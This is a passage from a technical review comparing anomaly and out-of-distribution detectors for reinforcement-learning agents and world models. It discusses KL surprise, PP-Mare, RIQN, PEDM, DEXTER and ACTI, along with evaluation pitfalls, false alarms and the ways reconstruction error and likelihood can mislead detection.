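To compare latent error with decoded error, Zollicoffer and colleagues built a second detector, PP-Mare, from the same world model. It decodes the latent state predicted before the image arrives and the one inferred afterward, and averages the absolute difference over all $N$ pixels:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left| D(\hat z_t)_j - D(z_t)_j \right| \le \lambda.$$

PP-Mare doesn't compare either picture with the real image, so it measures only the world model's part of the error in Bansal and colleagues' decomposition, not the reconstruction part. Like a latent score, it therefore misses anything that the encoder leaves out.

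PP-Mare also needs a threshold, $\lambda$, which Zollicoffer and colleagues tuned separately for each environment. The values ranged from 0.5 for two of the Atari games to 7 for a simulated walker, so a threshold that suits one task could work poorly on another.

They also tuned the settings of their third detector, RIQN, an ensemble method from *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* that scores each feature of the observation separately.

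### False alarms, delays and AUROC

The tests covered 41 changes in MiniGrid (simple grid puzzles), four Atari games and four simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control suite. In each test, a trained agent kept its old policy in the changed environment, and the delay started when the change first became observable.

The KL bound had a false alarm rate of at most 1% in every unchanged environment. PP-Mare had similar rates, except for 4% in the game Boxing and 3% in MiniGrid. RIQN's rate was 52% in MiniGrid, and it averaged 31% on Atari and 28% on DeepMind Control.

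The next table gives the AUROC for some of the changes, with the average delay in steps in parentheses. An AUROC listed as 0.99 is at least 0.99, and a delay listed as 0 is at most 0.01 steps.

| Change | KL bound | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid: agent teleported | 0.99 (0) | 0.96 (0.1) | 0.95 (6.3) |
| MiniGrid: lava around the goal | 0.73 (0.1) | 0.77 (0.2) | 0.76 (0) |
| Freeway: invisible cars | 0.99 (0) | 0.99 (2.3) | 0.94 (2.9) |
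| Seaquest: no enemies | 0.96 (0.2) | 0.68 (111.6) | 0.27 (45.3) |
| Boxing: one arm disabled | 0.71 (52.6) | 0.61 (22.5) | 0.51 (347.5) |
| Walker: longer thigh | 0.99 (0) | 0.73 (18.7) | 0.74 (8.1) |
| Walker: more friction | 0.96 (17.3) | 0.94 (2.4) | 0.70 (10.6) |
| Walker: mild image noise | 0.57 (17.6) | 0.41 (50.9) | 0.88 (2.7) |
| Humanoid: strong image noise | 0.99 (0) | 0.37 (258.5) | 0.98 (1.5) |
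| Quadruped: some extra damping | 0.51 (89.8) | 0.45 (49.1) | 0.43 (94.3) |
| Quadruped: more extra damping | 0.51 (112.9) | 0.42 (52.9) | 0.49 (103.0) |

The KL surprise had the highest AUROC, or tied for it, in 32 of the 41 changes. RIQN was best in seven, all on DeepMind Control, including all four tests with mild noise. PP-Mare was best in two. AUROC evaluates only the surprise score, but the false alarm rates and delays test the bound itself.

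Frequent false alarms can make detection delays short. A detector that fires at random on a fraction $p$ of steps has an average delay of $(1-p)/p$. On Cartpole, RIQN's false alarm rate was 68%, and random firing at that rate would give a delay of about half a step. RIQN raised an alarm within two to five steps of a change in damping there, but with that false alarm rate and an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.54, the short delay is weak evidence that it detected the change.

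On Quadruped, the KL bound's AUROC for changed damping was about 0.51, which is close to chance. By the same calculation, a detector that fired at random on 1% of steps would take 99 steps on average to raise an alarm, and the KL bound took 90 and 113. Its alarms may well have been ordinary false alarms that happened to come after the change.

Extra damping makes joints resist fast movement, so it affects velocities more than positions. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports that latent states learned from images preserve positions well but velocities less accurately. That could explain the missed changes, since DreamerV2 also learned from images here, but nobody has tested this explanation. Alternatively, the extra damping may have barely affected how the quadruped moved. On Cartpole, the KL surprise detected changed damping moderately well, with an AUROC of about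 0.78.

The KL surprise detected strong noise on every simulated body, with an AUROC of at least 0.91, but did much worse with mild noise. Consistent with this, *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same score in DreamerV3 grows with the strength of the noise. By contrast, PP-Mare had an AUROC of 0.37 for strong noise on Humanoid, which means its score was usually lower with the noise than without it. Perhaps both decoded pictures became similarly blurred. A comparison with the raw image would have shown the noise immediately.

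PP-Mare raised an alarm two to seven times faster than the KL bound in all four friction tests. In the Walker test in the table, the surprise separated normal from abnormal steps slightly better than PP-Mare's score did, so the bound's automatic limit was probably too high for this change. An operator who could lower it might get an earlier alarm, at the risk of more false ones.

Both methods depend on the underlying world model. When Zollicoffer and colleagues adapted the bound to IRIS, a transformer-based world model, its AUROC on three changes to Freeway fell from at least 0.98 to between 0.68 and 0.88. They suspect that IRIS had been trained too little on some situations in that game. A diffusion model that generates images directly has no latent distributions to compare, so they used PP-Mare for that model, and it reached an AUROC of about 0.98 on all three changes.

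Zollicoffer and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the surprise and how random the policy's choices were. An agent can therefore act just as decisively when its world model is badly wrong, so hesitation in its policy is not a reliable substitute for the surprise as an alarm.

### The false goal

In another MiniGrid test, Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal, so that reaching it no longer ended the task. They counted an alarm as correct if it came when the agent interacted with the false goal. The KL bound's accuracy was only 0.49, PP-Mare's was 0.46 and RIQN's was 0.21.

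Most of the KL bound's alarms came too early, and for a different reason. During training, the agent had always walked from the left side of the map through a door to the goal on the right. It had no reason to turn around, so its world model was trained on hardly any views of the door from the other side. With the goal disabled, the agent kept moving and saw the door from that side, and the bound flagged the view as new even though it had been possible all along.

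When the researchers trained an agent from both sides of the door, the accuracy rose to 0.91, which confirms that the early alarms came from a gap in the training data. The alarms correctly flagged the view as OOD and were wrong only if taken as evidence that the environment had changed.

The problem gets worse as an agent gets better at its task, because a skilled policy visits fewer places and makes fewer mistakes. Broader training is a good remedy when designers know which normal situations the policy avoids. Those situations are easy to identify in a grid with one door, but in a warehouse or on a road, many harmless views will be missing from the data, and a monitor can't tell them from real changes by the size of the error alone.

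### Decoded or latent error?

Decoded error is easier to interpret than a single KL value, especially when the observations are sensor readings, because it shows which readings the model predicted badly. A single KL value can indicate that something is wrong, but not where. In Domberg and Schildbach's arm test, the largest error was in the rotational velocity of the elbow, where the fault was, while the wrist and the base of the arm showed little or no change. They also used the errors to find flipped coordinate axes and delayed sensors while moving their drone controller from simulation to the real machine.

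It is harder to tell which part of an image is unfamiliar. *Evaluating the Use of Reconstruction Error for Novelty Localization* (2021) points out that many methods assume the pixels with the largest reconstruction error mark the unfamiliar region, although nobody had verified this. Prediction error can also be large where the image looks ordinary. After the push in the lunar-lander game, part of the heatmap lit up over empty sky because the model had predicted the lander would be there.

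An average over pixels also gives large areas more weight than important ones. In a 64 × 64 image, an obstacle that covers 16 pixels and changes each by 100 brightness levels raises the average error by 0.4, while a lighting change of one level in every pixel raises it by 1. Latent error can avoid this if the encoder's output changes with the obstacle but not with the lighting.

The strongest evidence for using latent prediction error as an alarm on video comes from outside reinforcement learning. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested models on pairs of nearly identical videos. One video in each pair was physically impossible, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never reappearing. V-JEPA, which predicts latent states, had a larger error on the impossible video in 98% of pairs on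 one benchmark, while a model that predicts pixels was close to chance.

That comparison is not conclusive, because V-JEPA's accuracy was only 66% and 62% on two other benchmarks, and the models differed in their training. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) adds that V-JEPA's error rises and falls similarly in both videos of a pair, so noise can easily change which average is higher. A robot's task is harder because it has no matching normal video to compare with. Garrido and colleagues found that the largest error worked better than the average for judging single videos, presumably because an impossible event can be brief.

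Latent error can also show where something happened if the encoder keeps a separate vector for each patch of the image. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *PATCH*, used this to monitor two robot arms, one folding a towel and the other placing a cup on a rack. The goal was to stop an arm when something blocked its path, but not when a hand or towel briefly passed through. They added parts to the monitor one at a time:

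| Monitor | Alarms on brief obstructions | Alarms on lasting obstructions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in latent patches | 97% | 98% |
| Same, only in the arm's planned path | 91% | 97% |
| Prediction error, given the planned actions | 31% | 94% |
| Same, ignoring the robot's own motion and requiring persistence | 7% | 97% |

All four versions detect nearly every lasting obstruction. Most of the improvement in detecting brief obstructions came from predicting the effects of the robot's actions and from waiting to see whether the error persisted. Waiting is a poor choice when a single frame matters, as when a person steps in front of a car. PATCH also needs fixed, calibrated cameras to determine which patches lie in the arm's path.

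Latent error also usually takes less time to compute. In Zollicoffer and colleagues' tests, the KL bound ran about 11 times as fast as PP-Mare, which decodes two images at every step. Domberg and Schildbach's method decodes 16 predictions per step, which takes little computation for a dozen sensor readings but much more for camera images. PATCH uses no decoder and takes 18 milliseconds per frame, fast enough for a robot that acts 30 times a second.

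A monitor can also combine prediction error with an estimate of the machine's condition. Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, did this for a small crane, using 240 real runs in which five people operated it. One network estimates a latent summary of the crane's properties, such as the strength of its motors, from recent movements. A world model uses this summary to predict the next state. The monitor raises an alarm if the summary drifts away from its values in normal runs or if the prediction error is too large. (The drift isn't a latent prediction error, since it compares the current estimate with earlier estimates rather than with a prediction.)

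Prediction error alone worked well with precise motion tracking but poorly with ordinary cameras. Average precision measures how well a score ranks faults above normal runs. With the switch to cameras, it fell by an average of 44% for three world models and simulators that used only prediction error. With both prediction error and the summary, it fell only from 0.93 to 0.77. The summary mostly detected motors that had lost a quarter or half of their speed, a loss within the range covered in training. Prediction error was much better at detecting collisions, which the summary could not represent.

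Beddow and colleagues also trained a decoder to recover motor strengths from the summary. With only camera input, it identified the failing motor in 88% of cases, but the estimate took about 80 steps, or four seconds, to settle after the fault began.

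## How do prediction-error detectors compare with others in fair tests?

A monitor can detect changes by measuring a world model's prediction error, or by looking for unusual patterns in the sensor readings without predicting the effects of the agent's actions. Researchers have built both kinds of detector, and which kind looks better depends heavily on the test.

### Five detectors

Danesh and Fern introduced RIQN (recurrent implicit quantile network) in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*. RIQN trains recurrent networks to predict each sensor reading from past readings, without using the agent's actions. The networks learn a distribution over the next reading, and RIQN's score is the average absolute distance between many samples from that distribution and the real reading.

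PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), which Haider, Roscher and colleagues introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2023), uses the action. Each network in its ensemble predicts a bell curve for the next state. PEDM draws samples from every network, and its score is the smallest squared distance between any sample and the real next state. Suppose a ball can bounce to −1 or to 1, and the samples cover both. If the ball lands at 1, the score is nearly 0 because some sample is close to it, whereas averaging over all the samples would give a large error. However, when the samples spread widely, one may land near an abnormal state by chance and give it a low score.

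DEXTER, by Nasvytis and colleagues, uses summary features of recent sensor values rather than predictions. It computes hundreds of these features from the last 10 values of each sensor, including the number of peaks and how strongly successive values are correlated. An isolation forest then scores the features. It repeatedly splits the training data at random values, and an unusual point ends up alone after only a few splits.

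Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replace DEXTER's 794 features per sensor with two. One is the mean of the window, and the other is the similarity between its latest value $x_w$ and the earlier ones:

$$k = s \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2} \sum_{i=1}^{w-1} (x_w - x_i)^2\right),$$

where $s$ and $\sigma$ are scaling constants. They report about 600 times less computation and an average gain in accuracy of about five percentage points over strong competitors. Most of DEXTER's features therefore seem to add little.

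Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, score whole transitions. They call a transition out-of-distribution if its probability in deployment differs from its probability in training. Their model is a conditional variational autoencoder, which compresses the next state and reconstructs it with the current state and action as extra inputs. A poor reconstruction suggests that the transition was unlikely in training. They set the alarm threshold by conformal calibration, as Ward and colleagues did, for a confidence level chosen in advance.

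### Adding up small errors

A weak fault may never produce one alarming score, but it can produce many slightly high ones. The cumulative sum method (CUSUM), from 1954, adds up the excess:

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k).$$

Here $e_t$ is the latest score, $\nu$ is its normal mean, and $k$ is a small allowance for noise. The sum grows while scores stay high and falls back to 0 when they return to normal.

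Suppose that $\nu = 1$ and $k = 0.5$, so that each step adds the score minus 1.5. In a clean episode with scores of 0.6, 2.0, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.7, the sum goes 0, 0.5, 0.2, 0, 0, so its largest value is 0.5. Now suppose that nine clean episodes have these largest values:

0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2

If the next clean episode comes from the same source as the other nine, its largest value is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It has a one in ten chance of exceeding all nine, so a threshold of 1.2 limits false alarms to 10% of clean episodes. This method is called conformal calibration. A designer who tolerates 20% can use a threshold of 0.9, and one who wants a guarantee of 1% needs at least 99 clean episodes.

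A fault then raises every score to 2.0. The sum rises to 0.5, 1.0 and then 1.5, and the alarm sounds on the third step. A threshold on single scores would work poorly here, because the clean episode also contained a score of 2.0.

The ranking argument assumes that the ranked cases are interchangeable, but successive steps of one episode are not. The example therefore uses one number per episode, as does DEXTER+C, the version of DEXTER with CUSUM.

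With an allowance of $k = 0.5$, a fault that raises every score from 1 to 1.4 never triggers an alarm. With no allowance, the sum drifts upward by chance in clean episodes, so the threshold has to be higher. Zollicoffer and colleagues note that RIQN's threshold and allowance need tuning for each environment, which requires some idea of how large the faults will be.

### Early results

Danesh and Fern tested RIQN on seven simulated bodies and vehicles, with four kinds of sensor fault and four changes in dynamics, such as wind or altered gravity. They left out changes that made the agent crash almost at once, because those are easy to detect. Averaged over the environments, RIQN's AUROC was 0.96 for sensor faults but only 0.83 for changed dynamics. With CUSUM, it raised false alarms on 7% to 17% of normal steps, a rate they consider far too high for practical use and want to see fall by orders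 of magnitude.

Nasvytis and colleagues expected one-step prediction to miss some faults entirely. They trained agents with random sensor noise, then made successive noise values depend on each other without making the noise stronger. Each reading was still off by an ordinary amount, and only the pattern over several steps was unusual. In the simplest test, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.51, about the same as guessing, while DEXTER had 0.89.

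On more ordinary changes, DEXTER did better when the changes were minor and PEDM did better when they were severe. Over ten minor changes to two environments, DEXTER averaged 0.74 and PEDM 0.65. On severe changes, PEDM rose to 0.93 and DEXTER fell to 0.65. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute this to DEXTER's need for a window of data, and suggest using both detectors.

### Why late scores look abnormal

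All these AUROCs compare scores from before and after a change in the same episode, so a detector can score well by responding to something other than the change. For example, a world model may predict a lander's landing much less accurately than its flight, because contact with the ground is harder to predict. Its error then rises late in every episode, with or without a fault.

Suppose a detector's scores in a clean episode are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and that a fault at step 4 leaves them unchanged. Every score from step 4 on is higher than every earlier score, so the AUROC is a perfect 1 even though the scores do not reflect the fault.

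Matched-time evaluation, which Mittag and colleagues use in *OOD-RL-Bench*, removes this advantage. They pair each faulty episode with a clean one run from the same random seed, and compare scores from the same period in both. In the example, the late scores are 4, 5 and 6 in both episodes, so the AUROC is 0.5 when ties count as half.

Eight detectors were tested on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, with nine kinds of fault. One detector measured how quickly similar trajectories drift apart, a quantity related to the Lyapunov exponent in chaos theory. Its average AUROC was 0.90 with the usual comparison but 0.54 when time steps were matched, so almost all of its apparent skill came from differences in time step. PEDM's average fell only from 0.94 to 0.87, and it ranked first.

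A test without faults shows the same problem directly. Mittag and colleagues labeled the later part of clean episodes "abnormal" and computed AUROCs as usual. The Lyapunov detector scored 0.81, and PEDM and four others scored between 0.64 and 0.68. The autoencoder scored 0.46, so its error, if anything, fell slightly over time.

Two runs compared at the same time step may be in different situations. If a stuck engine keeps the lander in the air, the lander in the matching run without the fault may already be on the ground. A higher score could then reflect the fault itself or just the difference between flying and standing still. Mittag and colleagues include such consequences of a fault on purpose, since they would also occur in real monitoring.

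### Fifteen detectors in six environments

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, used matched times in a much larger comparison. They began with an idea from physics. Some transitions are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, so a large prediction error is ambiguous. But if a transition is equally hard to predict backward, subtracting one difficulty from the other might leave only the fault. Their detector, ACTI, therefore trains a forward model $q_f$ and a reverse model $q_r$, and computes

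$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \log q_r(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t).$$

ACTI then calibrates this number by time step,

$$z_t = \frac{|i_t - \mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)},$$

where $\mu(t)$ and $\sigma(t)$ are the mean and standard deviation at step $t$ in clean episodes. Finally, it averages the last 20 values of $z_t$.

The test covered two small control tasks, three simulated walking or running bodies and a simplified version of the game Breakout. For each environment, Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies and repeated the whole procedure for each one, so the results don't depend on a single policy. Before testing any detector, they set five severity levels for each fault by measuring its effect on the recorded runs.

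Only four kinds of fault met the criteria in all six environments: random sensor noise, sensor readings dropping to zero, a sudden shift in all readings, and a stuck actuator. The table gives averages for most of the fifteen detectors. The false alarm column shows how many clean steps a detector would flag if its threshold were low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
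|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 13% | 11.1 |
| ACTI without actions | 0.949 | 15% | 17.5 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22% | 12.5 |
| Single forward model | 0.911 | 24% | 11.8 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 21% | 46.4 |
| DEXTER+C | 0.900 | 29% | 131.8 |
| Simple time-series features | 0.898 | 22% | 38.9 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 35% | 27.1 |
| Autoencoder | 0.861 | 33% | 30.7 |
| Distance from average state | 0.827 | 39% | 53.1 |
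| CUSUM on raw states | 0.740 | 51% | 182.5 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.630 | 83% | 225.3 |

ACTI's lead was largest for the weakest faults, where its AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.83 for PEDM and 0.78 for DEXTER.

ACTI's idea from physics did not measurably improve detection. Mittag and colleagues had decided in advance to compare ACTI with a version that uses only the forward model, with the same calibration and smoothing. The forward-only version's AUROC was higher by 0.002, which was not statistically significant, and its alarms came about two steps sooner. They now recommend the forward-only version over their own invention, which makes the result more convincing.

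The improvement came from simpler steps. At the middle level of severity, averaging over 20 steps raised ACTI's AUROC by 0.040, and calibrating by time step raised it by 0.009. Together that is 0.049, about the whole gap between the single forward model in the table and the calibrated, smoothed one. (The match is partly luck, since the gap covers all levels of severity.)

Calibration can help even when matched-time evaluation has removed the advantage of late scores. Suppose the clean scores at three late steps are 4, 5 and 6, and a fault adds 0.5 to each. The AUROC is only 0.67 because it compares every faulty score with every clean one, including those from other steps, and the faulty score of 4.5 is lower than the clean scores of 5 and 6. Calibrating by subtracting the normal score for each step makes every faulty score 0.5 and every clean score 0, which raises the AUROC to 1.

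PEDM might also benefit from smoothing and calibration by time step, but Mittag and colleagues describe neither for it. ACTI's lead of 0.041 is about as large as the gain from smoothing alone, so a smoothed PEDM might match ACTI, though they didn't test one. Their results support prediction error as a signal more than they support any particular model for computing it.

The study also shows how much a flawed test can exaggerate an improvement. In a pilot with one policy and the usual before-and-after comparison, using the agent's actions seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.09. With matched times and ten policies, the gain was 0.01. Eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM and ACTI, also distinguished early steps from late ones in episodes without any fault.

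### Reconstruction or prediction?

The autoencoder scores each state separately by its reconstruction error. The single forward model uses prediction error, the difference between the state it predicts and the state that follows, although Mittag and colleagues call this "forward reconstruction error". In the main test, prediction error had the higher AUROC in all six environments, by 0.05 on average.

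The difference is much larger for faults that leave each state looking normal. Some faults met the criteria in only a few environments, and Mittag and colleagues report them separately. Here are the AUROCs for several of these:

| Environment and fault | Autoencoder | Single forward model | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander: some readings shuffled in time | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| LunarLander: delayed readings | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
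| Acrobot: movements suddenly enlarged | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Breakout: movements suddenly enlarged | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| LunarLander: movements gradually enlarged | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Acrobot: movements gradually enlarged | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Breakout: movements gradually enlarged | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

The clearest example is Acrobot, a two-part pendulum that swings itself up. When a fault enlarges its movements, the pendulum still passes through familiar positions, so the autoencoder's detection is close to chance. A model that is given the previous state and action can detect the fault because the step from one position to the next is wrong.

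Prediction error doesn't always reveal a fault. In a different Acrobot test, the fault weakened movements only after certain actions, and no detector had an AUROC above 0.65. With delayed readings in Breakout, the single forward model had an AUROC of 0.49, while DEXTER+C reached 0.72. Delayed readings form an ordinary sequence that is out of step with the actions, and a single step may contain too little evidence of the mismatch.

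### Accuracy against delay

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, PEDM had the highest average AUROC but took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm, close to the longest delay the test could record. Its alarm threshold was the highest score from clean data, and scores from faulty data often stayed below it until late in the episode. When the fault suddenly enlarged the lander's movements, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.93 and a delay of 297 steps, compared with 0.90 and 27 steps for simple time-series features.

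In the larger study, PEDM's average delay was only 12.5 steps. The faults and environments were different, and Mittag and colleagues had also lowered the threshold to the 95th percentile of clean scores, which flags about 5% of clean steps. A detector that fired at random that often would have an average delay of 19 steps, only 6.5 steps longer than PEDM's. Some detectors were slower than random firing because their false alarms came in clusters, with long gaps between them.

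DEXTER+C's long delay has a similar explanation. Its threshold is based on the highest sum in each clean episode, to limit the share of clean episodes with a false alarm. This is much stricter than limiting the share of steps with a false alarm.

Smoothing also delays detection. At the middle level of severity, ACTI had an AUROC of 0.929 and a delay of 2.2 steps without smoothing. Averaging over 20 steps raised the AUROC to 0.969 and the delay to 6.2 steps. For a robot that acts 20 times a second, the extra four steps take 0.2 seconds, which is acceptable for detecting a worn motor but perhaps not for detecting a person stepping into the robot's path.

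Computing time matters less for most of these detectors. ACTI scores a step in about 2 microseconds and PEDM in about 220, fast enough for almost any robot. DEXTER takes 4 to 117 milliseconds depending on the environment, so it can't always keep up with a robot that has 50 milliseconds per step.

### Cameras, slow faults and real machines

These comparisons provide little evidence about world models that learn from camera images. In five of the six environments, each observation is a list of 6 to 45 numbers, such as positions and speeds. Breakout is the closest to images, but its picture is only a 10 × 10 grid. Mittag and colleagues turned four successive frames into 128 numbers with a fixed random formula, so there was no learned encoder that could discard something important. They also didn't include RIQN, DEEDEE or the detector by Prashant and colleagues.

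The mix of faults in the main test probably raises the scores. Three of the four are sensor faults that Mittag and colleagues added to recordings after the run had ended, so the agent never reacted to them. Only the fourth, a stuck actuator, affected what the agent did next. RIQN's results suggest that sensor faults are easier to detect than changed dynamics. All six environments are simulated, and faults occur one at a time.

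Calibrating by time step, like any comparison with clean runs, also requires the robot to work at the same pace each time, so it wouldn't suit a delivery robot that runs all day.

The main test leaves out gradual faults because they met the criteria in only three environments. In separate results, ACTI's AUROC for gradually enlarged movements was 0.72 on LunarLander and 0.81 on Breakout, well below its average in the main test. On Breakout, simple time-series features did better, at 0.85. CUSUM on raw states scored only 0.50 on LunarLander and 0.43 on Acrobot, although it should suit slow changes. This may be because the states stayed in their normal range.

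Predicting further ahead may help with slow faults. In Danesh and Fern's tests, RIQN detected a slowly drifting sensor much better when it predicted 10 or 20 steps ahead instead of one, because the drift had more time to build up. The same change made it worse at detecting a sensor that had shut down.

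## When is the error high without danger, or low despite it?

An alarm based on decoder error relies on high error meaning that the input is unfamiliar, and on unfamiliar input making the agent's next action unreliable. Either assumption can be wrong. A flickering screen causes a high prediction error every time a robot passes it, however familiar the screen is. Many unfamiliar inputs are also harmless. The policy that inserted a battery into a mouse worked almost as well after a large change in brightness, and in the false-goal test most early alarms came from a harmless view of a door.

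The error can also be low despite danger. Some detectors reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well, and an agent can pursue the wrong goal even when its model predicts the world correctly.

### Perfect reconstruction of something new

Suppose that an autoencoder's training data are points on the line $y = x$, all close to the origin. The simplest autoencoder that fits them stores one number:

$$E(x, y) = \frac{x + y}{2}, \qquad D(z) = (z, z).$$

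The point (3, 1) has a latent state of 2, which the decoder maps to (2, 2). The squared error is $(3-2)^2 + (1-2)^2 = 2$, so a detector could flag it. The decoder reconstructs the point (100, 100) exactly, with an error of 0, although the training data contained nothing like it. The error depends only on a point's distance from the line, not on its position along the line.

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) uses the same diagonal and proves more generally that a linear autoencoder has zero error at some points arbitrarily far from all the data. With $d$ latent numbers, it perfectly reconstructs every point on a $d$-dimensional plane, which extends infinitely.

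Nonlinear networks can have the same flaw. Most use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Far enough from the data, moving farther away no longer switches any units on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one. Sigmoid units mostly prevent this because they level off for large inputs, but in Bouman and Heskes's tests, networks with sigmoid units still reconstructed some points between two clusters too well.

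They also trained an image autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. By searching its latent space, they found an image that resembled none of these digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014. The lowest error for any real training digit was 8.47.

Finding such images through a deliberate search doesn't show that a robot will often encounter them. The problem also didn't appear in every training run, and regions of low error could vanish in one pass through the data and return in the next. This makes the problem hard to rule out, because clean data can't show whether a particular detector has such a region. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for one before relying on the detector. A planner that penalizes reconstruction error carries out a similar search whenever it plans. Someone who can alter an agent's observations can also mislead its world model on purpose. *Toward Adversarially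 Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) finds that more robust encoders help.

Low error on a new input is sometimes desirable. For example, one low-error region contained a 1 with a slant that was rare in the training data, and most users would want a detector to accept that digit.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

Suppose that every training point lies on either the horizontal axis or the vertical axis. A linear autoencoder needs two latent numbers to reconstruct both lines, and with two it reconstructs the entire plane. The point (5, 5) therefore has zero error, although no training point combined the two directions. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, call this "join blindness". It is a serious weakness for an agent, because many dangerous situations combine familiar parts in new ways, such as an ordinary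 box in a corridor that has always been clear.

A latent state that is too small causes the opposite problem, high errors on familiar inputs, because it keeps what all normal cases share and drops the details that distinguish them. On the same task with 4s, 5s and 7s, increasing the latent state from 2 to 9 numbers raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893, so the smaller one had probably dropped too much detail.

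Yamaç and colleagues also trained autoencoders on sharp photographs and tested whether reconstruction error could detect damaged ones. The numbers are AUROCs. The last column shows results for their remedy, which trains the network to turn an altered photograph back into the original and penalizes reconstructions that stay too close to the altered version.

| Damage | Plain autoencoder | VAE | With the remedy |
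|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 0.568 | 0.133 | 0.889 |
| Rain | 0.440 | 0.791 | 0.946 |
| Underwater | 0.295 | 0.449 | 0.967 |
| Average of 16 tests | 0.504 | 0.452 | 0.929 |

On average, the plain autoencoder was no better than guessing. The VAE did much worse than guessing on blur, because it reproduces fine detail poorly and blur removes fine detail. Under the strongest blur, its squared error was about a ninth of its error on sharp photographs. If a robot's camera went out of focus, a monitor like this would rate the blurred images as more normal than sharp ones.

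Training included artificial blur, so the remedy's score for blur is limited evidence that it works on unfamiliar damage, even though the test used realistic motion blur. The scores for rain and underwater photographs are better evidence, because training included neither.

*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) describes the common cause of all these failures. Ordinary training lowers the error on the training data but doesn't constrain it elsewhere, so the error won't necessarily rise where data are rarer, even though it ideally would.

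### Foreign images with a high likelihood

Modeling the density of the data directly and flagging inputs with a low likelihood is an alternative that can fail badly. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* using flow models, which are invertible networks that compute a likelihood for any input. Models trained on CIFAR-10, small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, photographs of house numbers, than to CIFAR-10 itself. For one type of flow, they showed that the problem would persist whatever values training gave the parameters. They concluded that the models seem to capture low-level statistics rather than what the images depict.

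*OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports the same reversal for a model trained on celebrity faces, and notes that it is strongest when the training images are more complex than the foreign ones. This resembles the VAE's problem with blur. The resemblance isn't a coincidence, since squared error is itself a likelihood in disguise. If a decoder's output is the mean of a bell curve with fixed variance $\sigma^2$, then

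$$-\log p(x \mid z) = \frac{\| x - D(z) \|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

The textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) gives one explanation, which is that ordinary data rarely lie at the peak of their own density. Suppose an image has 1,000 independent pixels, each following a bell curve with mean 0 (medium gray) and variance 1. The log-likelihood is $-\frac{1}{2} \sum_j x_j^2$ plus a constant. In an ordinary image the squares add up to about 1,000, so the first term is about −500. For a uniformly medium-gray image it is 0, the highest possible value, although the model would almost never generate such an image.

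This suggests raising an alarm when a likelihood is unusually high as well as unusually low. A similar two-sided rule for reconstruction error would probably have caught much of the blur that the VAE missed. It would still miss an unfamiliar image whose error was in the normal range.

Designers can't assume that a better decoder will make a world model better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), deliberately making a density model worse steadily improved its detection of unfamiliar images. Among flow models of different sizes, quality was not strongly associated with detection performance.

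Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, restores the expected order by disturbing each input before the flow model scores it. The disturbance is stronger for inputs that are less similar to a stored set of normal examples. The correction still works when the flow model receives noise instead of the image, so the comparison with stored examples probably accounts for most of the improvement.

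Robots that rely on readings such as joint angles and motor currents may be less exposed to this failure than robots that rely on cameras. These readings are tabular data, and *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the observation that the reversal is rare in such data. However, Bouman and Heskes found their simplest failures in two-dimensional tables, so reconstruction error can still mislead there.

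### Noise that never becomes predictable

High errors on familiar inputs often come from randomness. Suppose that a screen in a robot's view turns black (0) or white (1) at random in every frame. The best prediction for each pixel is 0.5, and the squared error is then 0.25 in every frame, no matter how long the model trains. In general, if an outcome has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat x$ is

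$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x - \hat x)^2\right] = \sigma^2 + (\mu - \hat x)^2.$$

The first term is irreducible noise. The second comes from the model's ignorance, and more data can reduce it. Prediction error includes both.

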